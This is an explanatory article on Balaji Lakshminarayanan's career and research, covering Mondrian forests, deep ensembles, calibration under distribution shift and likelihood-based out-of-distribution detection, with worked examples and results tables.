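# Balaji Lakshminarayanan: Career and Research from the Gatsby Unit to Google DeepMind

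## Doctoral research at the Gatsby Unit: random forests that report their uncertainty

Balaji Lakshminarayanan is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Most of his work aims to make models report how far each of their predictions can be trusted, which many models do badly. He is best known for deep ensembles, a method for neural networks from his time at DeepMind. His doctoral work was on random forests, an older kind of model.

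Lakshminarayanan took his doctorate at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a research institute of University College London (UCL). The computer science bibliography dblp dates his thesis to 2016. He then went to DeepMind and later to Google Brain, at that time Google's other large AI laboratory. His Google Research biography gives this sequence without dates, but a paper of his in the proceedings of a 2016 conference gives the Gatsby address, so he probably joined DeepMind around 2016. He was at Google Brain by 2021, when AMLD, a machine learning conference at the Swiss university EPFL, listed him as a staff research scientist there. Google merged the two laboratories in 2023, and the University of Oxford's *People* page for his former supervisor's group lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

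He published his first paper in 2009, with Raviv Raich and Xiaoli Fern, on identifying bird species from the syllables of their song. Two more followed in 2011, one on matrix factorisation and one on topic models. All three used probabilistic models.

Birdsong also helps explain two ideas that run through his career. Suppose a phone app identifies a bird from a recording and answers "wren, 80%". That figure expresses the app's predictive uncertainty, or how unsure the model is about a particular prediction, given as a probability or, where the answer is a number, as a spread. The app has good calibration if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% are right. An accurate app can still be poorly calibrated. If it is right nine times in ten but always shows 99%, its users will trust it too much.

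Suppose the developers trained the birdsong app on clean spring recordings from a wood, and people use it beside a road in November. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. A car alarm is a more extreme case. It is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning a kind of input that was absent from the training data. The app can only answer with bird names, so it should spread its probability thinly over many of them, but neural networks often pick one name with high confidence. One remedy is an ensemble, in which developers train several models for the same task and combine their predictions. If ten versions of the app name six different species, their disagreement is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

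### Teh, Roy and the particle methods

Yee Whye Teh, who works on Bayesian statistics and machine learning, supervised Lakshminarayanan's doctorate. Teh was a lecturer and then a reader at the Gatsby Unit from 2007 to 2012 before moving to Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yee Whye Teh* page. Lakshminarayanan kept his Gatsby affiliation, and the main papers from the doctorate list him at Gatsby and Teh at Oxford. The third author on those papers is Daniel Roy, who was at Cambridge when the work began and at Toronto by 2015. Roy and Teh had already invented the Mondrian process, a way of randomly dividing a space with straight lines, which became the basis of the best-known part of the doctorate. The thesis is titled *Decision trees and forests: a probabilistic perspective*.

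A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether the pitch is above 4 kHz, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. Each test splits a region of the input space in two, so the finished tree divides the space into boxes. Classic algorithms build one tree from the top down, choosing the split that looks best at each step. The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible trees, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. This gives many plausible trees, and their disagreement reflects the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

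Calculating that posterior exactly is usually infeasible. The standard approximation, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), starts from a complete tree and makes many small random edits to it. *Top-down particle filtering for Bayesian decision trees* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2013) returned to building trees from the root down. Its method starts with many copies of a bare root, called particles, and grows them in stages. At each stage, a node randomly splits or stops, and deeper nodes are less likely to split. The algorithm then weights each partial tree by how well it fits the labels and resamples, which duplicates good trees and drops poor ones. The prior already discourages deep trees, so the method has no separate pruning step. The paper tested it on datasets of 19,020 and 10,992 points, whereas earlier work had mostly used small datasets, such as a breast cancer dataset with 683. Its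 accuracy was comparable to that of the most popular MCMC method, and it ran in less than a tenth of the time.

Two years later the three applied the idea to Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a model that adds up many small trees, 200 by default, each fitted to what the others leave unexplained. Existing samplers changed one tree at a time through local moves, such as growing a leaf or pruning a pair of leaves. These samplers explore slowly when the best trees are deep or the data have many dimensions. A sampler that has not explored properly may still predict well on average, but it gets the uncertainty intervals wrong, and people often choose BART for those intervals. Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2015), in *Particle Gibbs for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, used a particle filter to propose a whole new tree in one step, with one particle fixed to the current tree. They found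 that it beat existing samplers in many settings. *Bayesian additive regression trees for probabilistic programming* (2022) describes *PyMC-BART*, a package for the statistics library PyMC that uses a sampler inspired by theirs.

### How a Mondrian forest grows

A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees with some randomness in how each one grows. The usual kinds need all the training data at once. If data arrive in a stream, the user must either keep retraining from scratch or use an online forest, which updates with each new example. The online forests of the early 2010s used data inefficiently because every new leaf needed fresh examples before it could be split. Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2014) avoided this in *Mondrian Forests* by choosing the splits without using the labels.

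A single Mondrian tree grows like this:

1. Draw the smallest box that encloses the training points at the current node.
2. Draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution whose rate is the sum of the box's side lengths. Big boxes tend to split soon and small ones late.
3. Add the wait to the time at which the parent node split. If the total exceeds a preset lifetime, stop and make the node a leaf.
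4. Otherwise choose a dimension with probability proportional to the length of the box along it, cut at a uniformly random place on that side, and repeat from the first step for each half.

For a box with sides of 0.6 and 0.2, the rate is 0.8, the average wait is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the cut falls across the longer side with probability 3/4. In their experiments, the authors set the lifetime to infinity and paused splitting at a node whenever all its points had the same label. Each cut applies only inside the box that encloses the data. The online update depends on leaving cuts outside that box unspecified.

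When a new point arrives outside a node's box, the algorithm measures how far the point lies outside the box along each dimension, adds up these distances, and draws a second exponential wait with that sum as its rate. If the new wait ends before the node's existing split time, the algorithm adds a new cut above the old one, somewhere in the gap between the old box and the new point. If it ends later, the old cut stays on top, the algorithm extends it to cover the larger box, and the point moves down to the next node. In the paper's toy example, two points have a cut between them at time 2.42. A third point lands outside their box and its wait is 1.01, so the new cut becomes the root of the tree.

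The result has exactly the distribution that training on all the data at once would give, regardless of the order in which the points arrived. This follows from the properties of exponential waiting times. If the old box has total side length L and the overhang is e, a batch run on the full data would wait for its first cut with a clock of rate L + e. The earlier of two independent clocks with rates L and e has the same distribution, and the e clock comes first with probability e/(L + e), which is also the chance that a uniformly placed cut lands in the overhang. The tree already stores the L clock's time, so the update only has to draw the e clock's time and compare the two. If the new cut comes first, the old node moves down a level and keeps its time. Exponential waits are memoryless, so the rest of its wait still has the correct distribution. *Inference with Mondrian Random Forests* (2023)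 attributes the efficiency of updates, which typically affect only a small fraction of the cells, to the same memoryless property.

The method uses the labels afterwards. Each node holds a distribution over the classes, with a prior that pulls it towards its parent's, so the distribution at a leaf with two training points also draws on data from the larger boxes above it. The forest takes a plain average of the predictions of independently grown trees. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that this is model combination and not Bayesian averaging over trees, a departure from the particle papers.

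### The 2014 experiments

The tests used four standard classification datasets: *usps* (7,291 training examples with 256 features), *satimages* (3,104 with 36), *letter* (15,000 with 16) and *dna* (1,400 with 180). Every forest had 100 trees, and the training data arrived in 100 batches. The comparison methods were an online forest by Amir Saffari and colleagues and two kinds of batch forest, Leo Breiman's original random forest and extremely randomized trees, which use randomly chosen candidate cuts. Both batch methods were retrained on the data received so far.

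On the first three datasets, Mondrian forests nearly matched the accuracy of batch forests trained on the same share of the data, and were clearly more accurate than Saffari's. In the timing test, they also trained at least ten times faster than Saffari's forest and the retrained batch forests. That test compared only the researchers' own Python programs and excluded Breiman's forest, which they ran from an optimised C library. The speed advantage should widen on longer streams, since the total time for updating grows roughly as N log N in the number of points, against N² log N for retraining after every point.

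Mondrian trees choose their cuts without using the labels, which hurt accuracy on the *dna* data. Many of its 180 features are irrelevant to the answer, and a Mondrian tree cuts along those as readily as along the useful ones. The Mondrian forest still beat Saffari's forest but fell behind Breiman's and the version of extremely randomized trees that uses the labels. Keeping only the 60 most relevant features improved accuracy significantly. However, that requires knowing beforehand which features matter, which is awkward for a method meant to learn from data as they arrive.

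Statisticians later proved guarantees that the 2014 paper lacked. *Universal consistency and minimax rates for online Mondrian Forests* (2017) proposed a modified online version and proved that its error approaches the best achievable as data accumulate, at the fastest rate any method can guarantee for the class of problems studied. In 2016, Lakshminarayanan worked on a related method, the Mondrian kernel, with Matej Balog, Zoubin Ghahramani, Roy and Teh. According to the abstract on the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Non-parametric Bayesian Methods* page, the method samples trees the same way Mondrian forests do but fits them jointly, which links forests to kernel methods, models based on similarity between inputs.

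### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Although the 2014 forest was built using probability, the paper measured only its accuracy and speed. Nobody had yet checked whether its uncertainty estimates were any good. *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2015), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2016, examined this for problems where the answer is a number.

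The standard of comparison was the Gaussian process, which predicts a bell curve for every input. The curve is narrow near the training data and widens back to the prior far away from it. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of data points, so large datasets force approximations. Ordinary forests take little computation, but their uncertainty doesn't widen in this way. An input far outside the training data still falls into some leaf in every tree, and if those leaves give similar predictions, the forest's output looks certain.

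Mondrian trees can take account of an input's distance from the training data because their cuts stop at the edge of that data. As a test input moves down the tree, it can branch off at any node where it falls outside the box around the node's training data, just as a new training point would. The chance of branching off at a node is 1 − exp(−Δη), where Δ is the time between the parent's split and the node's own, and η is the total distance by which the input lies outside the box. With Δ = 1, the chance is about 10% for η = 0.1, 63% for η = 1 and 95% for η = 3. The chance is zero inside the box. The tree's prediction is a mixture of bell curves, one for each place where the input might branch off, weighted by these chances. A distant input probably branches off near the root, where the curve is broad and close to the prior. Predictive uncertainty therefore grows as an input moves away from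 the training data, a property that Lakshminarayanan's later work on neural networks calls distance awareness.

In a small two-dimensional test, the Mondrian forest's uncertainty rose smoothly outside the region with training data, while the uncertainty of Breiman's forest stayed low there. In a larger test, Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors predicted flight delays from eight attributes, such as the aircraft's age and the departure time. They trained forests of ten trees on up to five million flights and tested them on the next 100,000. They compared the results with published figures for the robust Bayesian committee machine (rBCM), the best large-scale approximation to a Gaussian process at the time. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) and the negative log predictive density (NLPD), which penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. Lower is better for both.

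| Method | 700,000 flights | 2 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| rBCM (approximate Gaussian process) | 27.1 / 9.1 | 34.4 / 8.4 | 35.5 / 8.8 |
| Breiman's random forest | 24.07 / 5.06 | 27.3 / 5.19 | 39.47 / 6.90 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 24.32 / 6.22 | 27.95 / 6.16 | 38.38 / 8.41 |
| Mondrian forest | 26.57 / 4.89 | 29.46 / 4.97 | 40.13 / 6.91 |

The abstract's claim that Mondrian forests outperform approximate Gaussian processes holds for NLPD at all three sizes, but not for plain error at five million flights, where every forest loses to rBCM. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning changes in the data over time, and when they shuffled the flights, the forests' error fell to between 31 and 34. They had no shuffled result for rBCM, so this explains the forests' high error but doesn't settle which method is better. The Mondrian forest is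 also the least accurate of the three forests in every column, and Breiman's forest nearly matches the Mondrian forest's NLPD with a crude uncertainty estimate taken from the variance between its trees.

The calibration results favour the Mondrian forest more clearly. On the 700,000-flight data, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true delays contained about 90% for the Mondrian forest, 83% for Breiman's random forest and 72% for extremely randomized trees. At five million flights, the Mondrian figure fell to 83%, still the best of the three. The same check could not be run on rBCM because its code was not public, so the evidence for better calibration comes only from comparisons with other forests.

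They also used the forest to guide Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best settings of an expensive system by testing ones that look promising or uncertain. The forest got closer to the optimum than SMAC, an established tool built on Breiman's forest, on three of four benchmarks, and both found the optimum on the fourth. The SMAC scores came from an earlier publication.

The paper identifies two weaknesses in its method. A forest with constant predictions at its leaves cannot predict a value beyond the range it saw in training, whereas a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel can continue a trend beyond that range. Irrelevant features also still hurt performance, as they did on the *dna* data. They affect the uncertainty too, because the overhang η sums distances along every feature, so an input can look far from the training data because of an irrelevant one.

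## DeepMind: deep ensembles and the failures of generative models

At DeepMind, Lakshminarayanan moved from forests to neural networks, which were accurate but often overconfident. In December 2016, he and his colleagues Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell released his best-known paper, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It proposed a remedy for overconfidence that needed almost no new techniques. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights, then average the predictions of the resulting networks, which together are called a deep ensemble.

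### Bayesian networks and dropout

Most research on uncertainty in neural networks at the time was Bayesian. In a Bayesian neural network, the prior and posterior are distributions over the network's weights instead of over decision trees, and the prediction is an average over plausible settings of those weights. The exact calculation is again infeasible, so researchers had devised many approximations, including one described in a 2015 paper that Blundell co-wrote. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that these methods were slow to train and hard to implement, and that their uncertainty estimates depended on the quality of the approximation and the prior.

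The most convenient approximation was Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had recently proposed. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Users normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, passed each input through the network many times, and used the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

They interpreted this as approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors doubted this, because a posterior has to depend on the training data, and users often fix the dropout rate without looking at the data. They thought it more likely that dropout works as an ensemble of many networks that share weights, which led them to try an ensemble of separate networks.

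### The recipe

The first ingredient is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if only the true probabilities earn the best expected score. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today, and the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of p has an expected score of 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. The usual training loss for classifiers is already this log score, so it needs no change.

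Networks that predict a number do need one. They usually output a single value and learn by minimising squared error, which gives them no way to express doubt. In the recipe, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

log σ² / 2 + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

where y is the true answer. The second term penalises a network that claims a small variance and then misses, and the first stops it from claiming a large variance everywhere. If the average squared error on some kind of input is e², the loss is lowest at σ² = e².

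The second component, adversarial training, is optional. For each training example, the algorithm determines whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the loss, shifts the feature that way by 1% of its range, and trains on the altered copy as well as the original. This encourages the network to give similar predictions for nearby inputs.

The last ingredient is the ensemble, which has five networks by default. Random forests often train each tree on a different resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the three authors found that resampling made their networks worse. They therefore train every network on all the data. Random starting weights and a random order of examples make the networks different enough.

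For classification, the ensemble averages the predicted probabilities. For regression with M networks, the combined mean and variance are

μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*².

The variance formula adds the average of the networks' own variances to the variance of their means. Suppose three networks predict 1, 2 and 6, each with variance 1. The combined mean is 3. The average of σₘ² + μₘ² is (2 + 5 + 37)/3 = 14.67, and subtracting 9 leaves a variance of 5.67. Of this, 1 comes from the networks' own variances and 4.67 from their disagreement. If they had predicted 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, the mean would be the same, but the variance would be 1.007.

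### What the experiments found

The first large test used ten standard regression datasets on which other researchers had published results for Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, a Bayesian method. Each ensemble had five small networks. The main score was NLPD, the same measure used in the flight-delay tests, and lower is better. Deep ensembles had the best average on eight of the ten datasets, though several margins were within the error bars. Their plain error was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten, again often within the error bars. The paper attributes the higher error to training on the log score instead of squared error.

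An appendix shows how much each ingredient contributed. The table gives the NLPD for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Monte Carlo dropout | Five networks, disagreement only | One network, learned variance | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
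| Protein | 2.89 | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

The second column shows a common shortcut, in which the networks learn from squared error and their disagreement is the only measure of uncertainty. This shortcut is badly overconfident. On another dataset, its intervals were meant to contain 80% of the answers but contained only 20%. Most of the improvement over the shortcut comes from the learned variance, and averaging five such networks adds a smaller gain. On the ship propulsion data, however, the shortcut did as well as the full method.

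In image classification, the ensembles beat dropout on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Adversarial training helped on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the team had only enough computing power to test the effect of ensemble size. The error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

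The team next tested OOD inputs by training networks on MNIST digits and showing them NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same image format. The ensemble's predictions spread more evenly over the ten digits as the team added networks, as they should for unfamiliar inputs. Dropout's predictions spread much more slowly with extra passes, and it still labeled some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a similar result. An ImageNet ensemble trained only on dogs also became less certain about other subjects as it grew.

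The last test imitated a system that hands difficult cases to a person. It mixed digits with letters, discarded every prediction below a chosen confidence, and measured accuracy on the rest. Any digit label for a letter is wrong, so a model does well only if it gives letters low confidence. Dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble was far more reliable.

These comparisons gave dropout as many passes as the ensemble had networks, but they did not equalise the amount of training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an ensemble of M networks takes M times the training and memory of a single network, whereas dropout needs only one trained network.

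### The retinal disease study

DeepMind soon used ensembles in medical research. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and recommends how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. Lakshminarayanan was one of more than thirty authors, and the paper's list of contributions credits him with work on "the uncertainty estimation".

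The system uses a segmentation network to label each point of the scan as one of 15 types, such as a tissue or an image fault, and a classification network that uses those labels to recommend a referral. The team trained five copies of each network. On 997 patients, the system's referrals were wrong 5.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the best two of eight experts when they saw only the scan. When the experts could also see a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes, five of them came close to the system's performance.

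The team then tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, which the networks had not been trained on. The error rate rose to 46.6%, and the five segmentation networks produced very different maps of the same eye. Retraining the segmentation networks with 152 additional scans reduced the errors to 4 wrong referrals in 116. The disagreement between the networks had been a visible sign of the problem. De Fauw and colleagues mention automatic quality control as a possible use for it, but they did not test how many wrong referrals it would have caught.

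### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of four networks has four times the parameters of one, and a developer could instead use a single larger network with as many parameters. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that the larger network gives the same benefits. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the disagreement between them. If disagreement gives extra warning that data has changed, it should be higher on changed data even among inputs where the members are equally unsure individually. In ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, disagreement rose on changed data, but the difference nearly vanished once they held the members' own uncertainty fixed.

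They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single ResNet-18 four times as wide. The two had almost the same overall score and improved on a standard ResNet-18 for much the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. They also compared accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on changed data across many models. Ensembles fell on the same trend line as single networks, so they were no more accurate on changed data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict.

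Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) argued for this mathematically in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They studied simplified networks in which only the last layer is trained and there are more units than training examples. In that setting, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide network. The members' disagreement measures how far a typical member is from that wide network, rather than a shortage of data.

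The objection is strong, but Abe and colleagues used altered datasets with the same classes as the training data, so they didn't repeat the NotMNIST test, where every input belongs to an unknown class. They also accept that ensembling reliably improves a network and that training one large model to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

Recent work on language models found a clearer advantage for ensembles when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (word fragments), with no limit on computation. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated that loss on unseen text, where lower is better, would level off at 3.43 for a single model as it grew and at 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models as members were added. An ensemble of three was enough to beat the single model's estimated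 limit. One small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the gain while avoiding most of the computation needed to run the ensemble. They suggest that ensembles help because separately trained members learn different useful features. The features in Dern and colleagues' simplified networks are random and fixed, which may be why the two results differ.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found the same pattern when models were trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. An ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide, for the same computation. Averaging reduces the errors specific to each model, which repeated training amplifies, but it cannot remove errors that all the models learn from their shared data.

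Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, respond most directly to Abe and colleagues. In their tests, most ensembles still had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same budget, but the gap generally narrowed as models grew. If the trends continue, ensembles will eventually have the lower loss. They also found that, at larger sizes, disagreement between ensemble members showed what a model had failed to learn better than the spread of its own probabilities did. This method cannot detect errors that every member makes, though the share of such errors falls as models grow.

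So the larger network often predicts better when there is plenty of data, and the ensemble when the same data must be used many times. Ensembles that use less compute lose much of the benefit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that members lose about 63% of their disagreement when they share the first half of their training. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes a similar problem when members are fine-tuned from one pre-trained model. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model is now the usual way to build a specialised system.

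Deep ensembles nevertheless remain a standard point of comparison. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls them the "de facto gold standard", but notes that their advantage narrows once individual members are well calibrated. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a deep ensemble to classify astronomical images. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares an ensemble of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout for predicting the results of car crash simulations. The ensemble's uncertainty band comes only from disagreement between the networks, a shortcut that performed badly in 2016. That may matter less here because a simulator's outputs contain no measurement noise.

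Researchers also dispute the 2016 paper's description of its method as non-Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that a deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian method whose prior is learned from the data. Abe and colleagues had warned against treating an ensemble's members as samples from a true posterior, because the members don't disagree on changed data in the way posterior samples should.

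### When generative models prefer the wrong images

Lakshminarayanan also worked on generative models, which learn what the inputs look like. He wrote *Distribution matching in variational inference* (2018) with Mihaela Rosca and Shakir Mohamed. His next project on generative models reused that paper's designs for variational autoencoders (VAEs), which generate data from a compressed code.

That project tested an old idea for catching OOD inputs. Many generative models assign each input a likelihood, a probability density that should be high for inputs like the training data. A developer could therefore put such a model in front of a classifier and reject any input with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. Eric Nalisnick led the work, and Teh, Lakshminarayanan's former supervisor,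 was a co-author.

They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and then gave it the house numbers of SVHN. The paper reports likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers, which the model had not been trained on. The same thing happened when the team trained on photographs of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, had the same problem. A Glow model trained on the house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

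Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues argue that SVHN gets higher likelihoods because it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around that average. A bell curve's density is highest at its centre, so points packed close to the centre have a higher average density than points drawn from the curve itself. By the same reasoning, plain grey images, which hardly vary at all, should have even higher likelihoods. The team found that images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension, and that making ordinary images greyer raised their likelihood.

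For a restricted version of Glow, they turned this into a formula. They approximated the log-likelihood near the shared average with a quadratic curve and subtracted CIFAR-10's expected value from SVHN's. The result was

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²).

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. The α terms depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the bell-shaped distribution from which the model generates images. The α terms are squared and so can't be negative, which means the formula gives SVHN a higher likelihood whatever the model learns. Averaging several models doesn't remove an error they all make. This fits another test, in which the team averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, following the deep ensembles paper, and the gap hardly changed.

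The derivation is an approximation that assumes equal averages, and it covers only the restricted Glow, not the standard version, VAEs or PixelCNN. In standard Glow, most of the preference for SVHN came from a term that the restriction holds constant, which measures how much the model stretches the space around each image. The paper concludes that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of what the images show, and it warns against relying on likelihood alone to spot unfamiliar inputs. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the same failure in Glow that year. Other groups had some success with different scores or with training on examples of outliers, and Lakshminarayanan returned to the problem at Google Brain with a method that compares two likelihoods.

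## Google Brain: testing uncertainty under changed data, and cheaper methods

The method that compares two likelihoods appeared in June 2019, the same month as a large benchmark of uncertainty methods. Lakshminarayanan wrote both papers mainly with people at Google Research, the division that included Google Brain, but both papers, and another from December 2019, list his affiliation as DeepMind. A paper from June 2020 lists Google Research, so he probably moved in the first half of 2020, after working with his future colleagues for at least a year.

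According to AMLD's 2021 profile, he also co-organised several workshops on "Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning" and served as an area chair, overseeing the review of a batch of papers, for four machine learning conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AISTATS. He gave a tutorial at NeurIPS in 2020 with Dustin Tran and Jasper Snoek, Google researchers who co-wrote many of his papers from this period.

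### Calibration when the data change

Developers usually check calibration on data much like the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether a model that passes this check stays calibrated when the data change. Snoek and Lakshminarayanan were the corresponding authors. The team compared existing methods on the same tasks. These methods included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and a Bayesian network trained by variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution.

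They also tested temperature scaling, a way to recalibrate a trained network that takes little computation. A classifier gives each class a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 4, the network is 98% confident. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers its confidence to 88% without changing the predicted class.

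For images, the team applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five strengths each. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Predictions made at 90% confidence that are right 70% of the time have a gap of 0.2. The table gives the median ECE across the corrupted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the test sets exceeded.

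| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling did well on mildly corrupted images but fell far behind ensembles on badly corrupted ones, because it makes the same correction for every input. A divisor of 2 may be right for clear photographs, where the network is only somewhat overconfident. The network makes many more mistakes on blurred photographs and needs a larger divisor for them, but the developer set the divisor using clear photographs.

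For the text test, the team trained networks to sort posts from ten newsgroups, then tested them on posts from ten other newsgroups and on unrelated sentences from another collection. Only ensembles were consistently less certain about the other newsgroups, and temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty there. In a third test, the networks predicted clicks on online advertisements while the team replaced more and more of the input values with random ones. Temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no recalibration. Ensembles gave the best probabilities until about 60% of the values were random, after which dropout did better.

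Variational inference beat every other method on altered MNIST digits, but the team struggled to make it work on ImageNet or with the text network. They concluded that rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to rankings elsewhere, which matters because many uncertainty papers had relied on MNIST.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles do better only because they have more parameters. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. But doubling the filters only multiplies the parameters by about four, while the ensemble had ten times as many, so the later comparison by Abe and colleagues is a fairer test. Five members were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

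### Dividing out the background

Jie Ren led the work on likelihoods, which began with the medical problem of identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. A classifier can only name species in its training data, and the paper cites estimates that 60–80% of bacterial sequences in real samples come from unidentified species. A generative model could in principle flag these sequences by their low likelihood, but Lakshminarayanan and his DeepMind colleagues had already shown that likelihood can fail badly on images.

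Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attributed the misleading likelihoods to the background. In a model trained on small photographs of clothing, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. Black pixels are easy to predict, and handwritten digits have many of them, so the digits got higher likelihoods than the clothes. Similarly, the proportion of the letters G and C in a DNA fragment strongly affected its likelihood, whether or not the fragment contained patterns typical of the known bacteria.

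Their solution was to train a second model on damaged copies of the training data. They replaced a random share of the pixels or letters, usually 10–20%, which destroys the distinctive patterns but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. The score for an input x is then

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the original model and p₀ is the background model. If both predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

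Suppose the background of a handbag photograph contributes −100 to the log-likelihood and the bag itself −60, while a digit image gets −50 for its background and −80 for the digit. The totals are −160 and −130, so the original model rates the digit as more likely. The background model was not trained on intact handbags, so it might give the bag −90 and the digit the same −80. If both models score the backgrounds equally, subtracting the background model's total from the original's gives 30 for the handbag and 0 for the digit, which is the right order. In the real experiment, the digits' scores clustered around zero and the clothes' scores were mostly positive.

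The results use AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photographs | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| 10 known classes of bacteria | 60 classes discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

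The bacteria test is much closer to real use. The familiar classes were discovered before 2011 and the test classes after 2016, and all were cut into fragments of 250 letters. The ratio outperformed an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which scored 0.695, but still ranked about one pair in four incorrectly. It did better on bacteria genetically further from the familiar ones.

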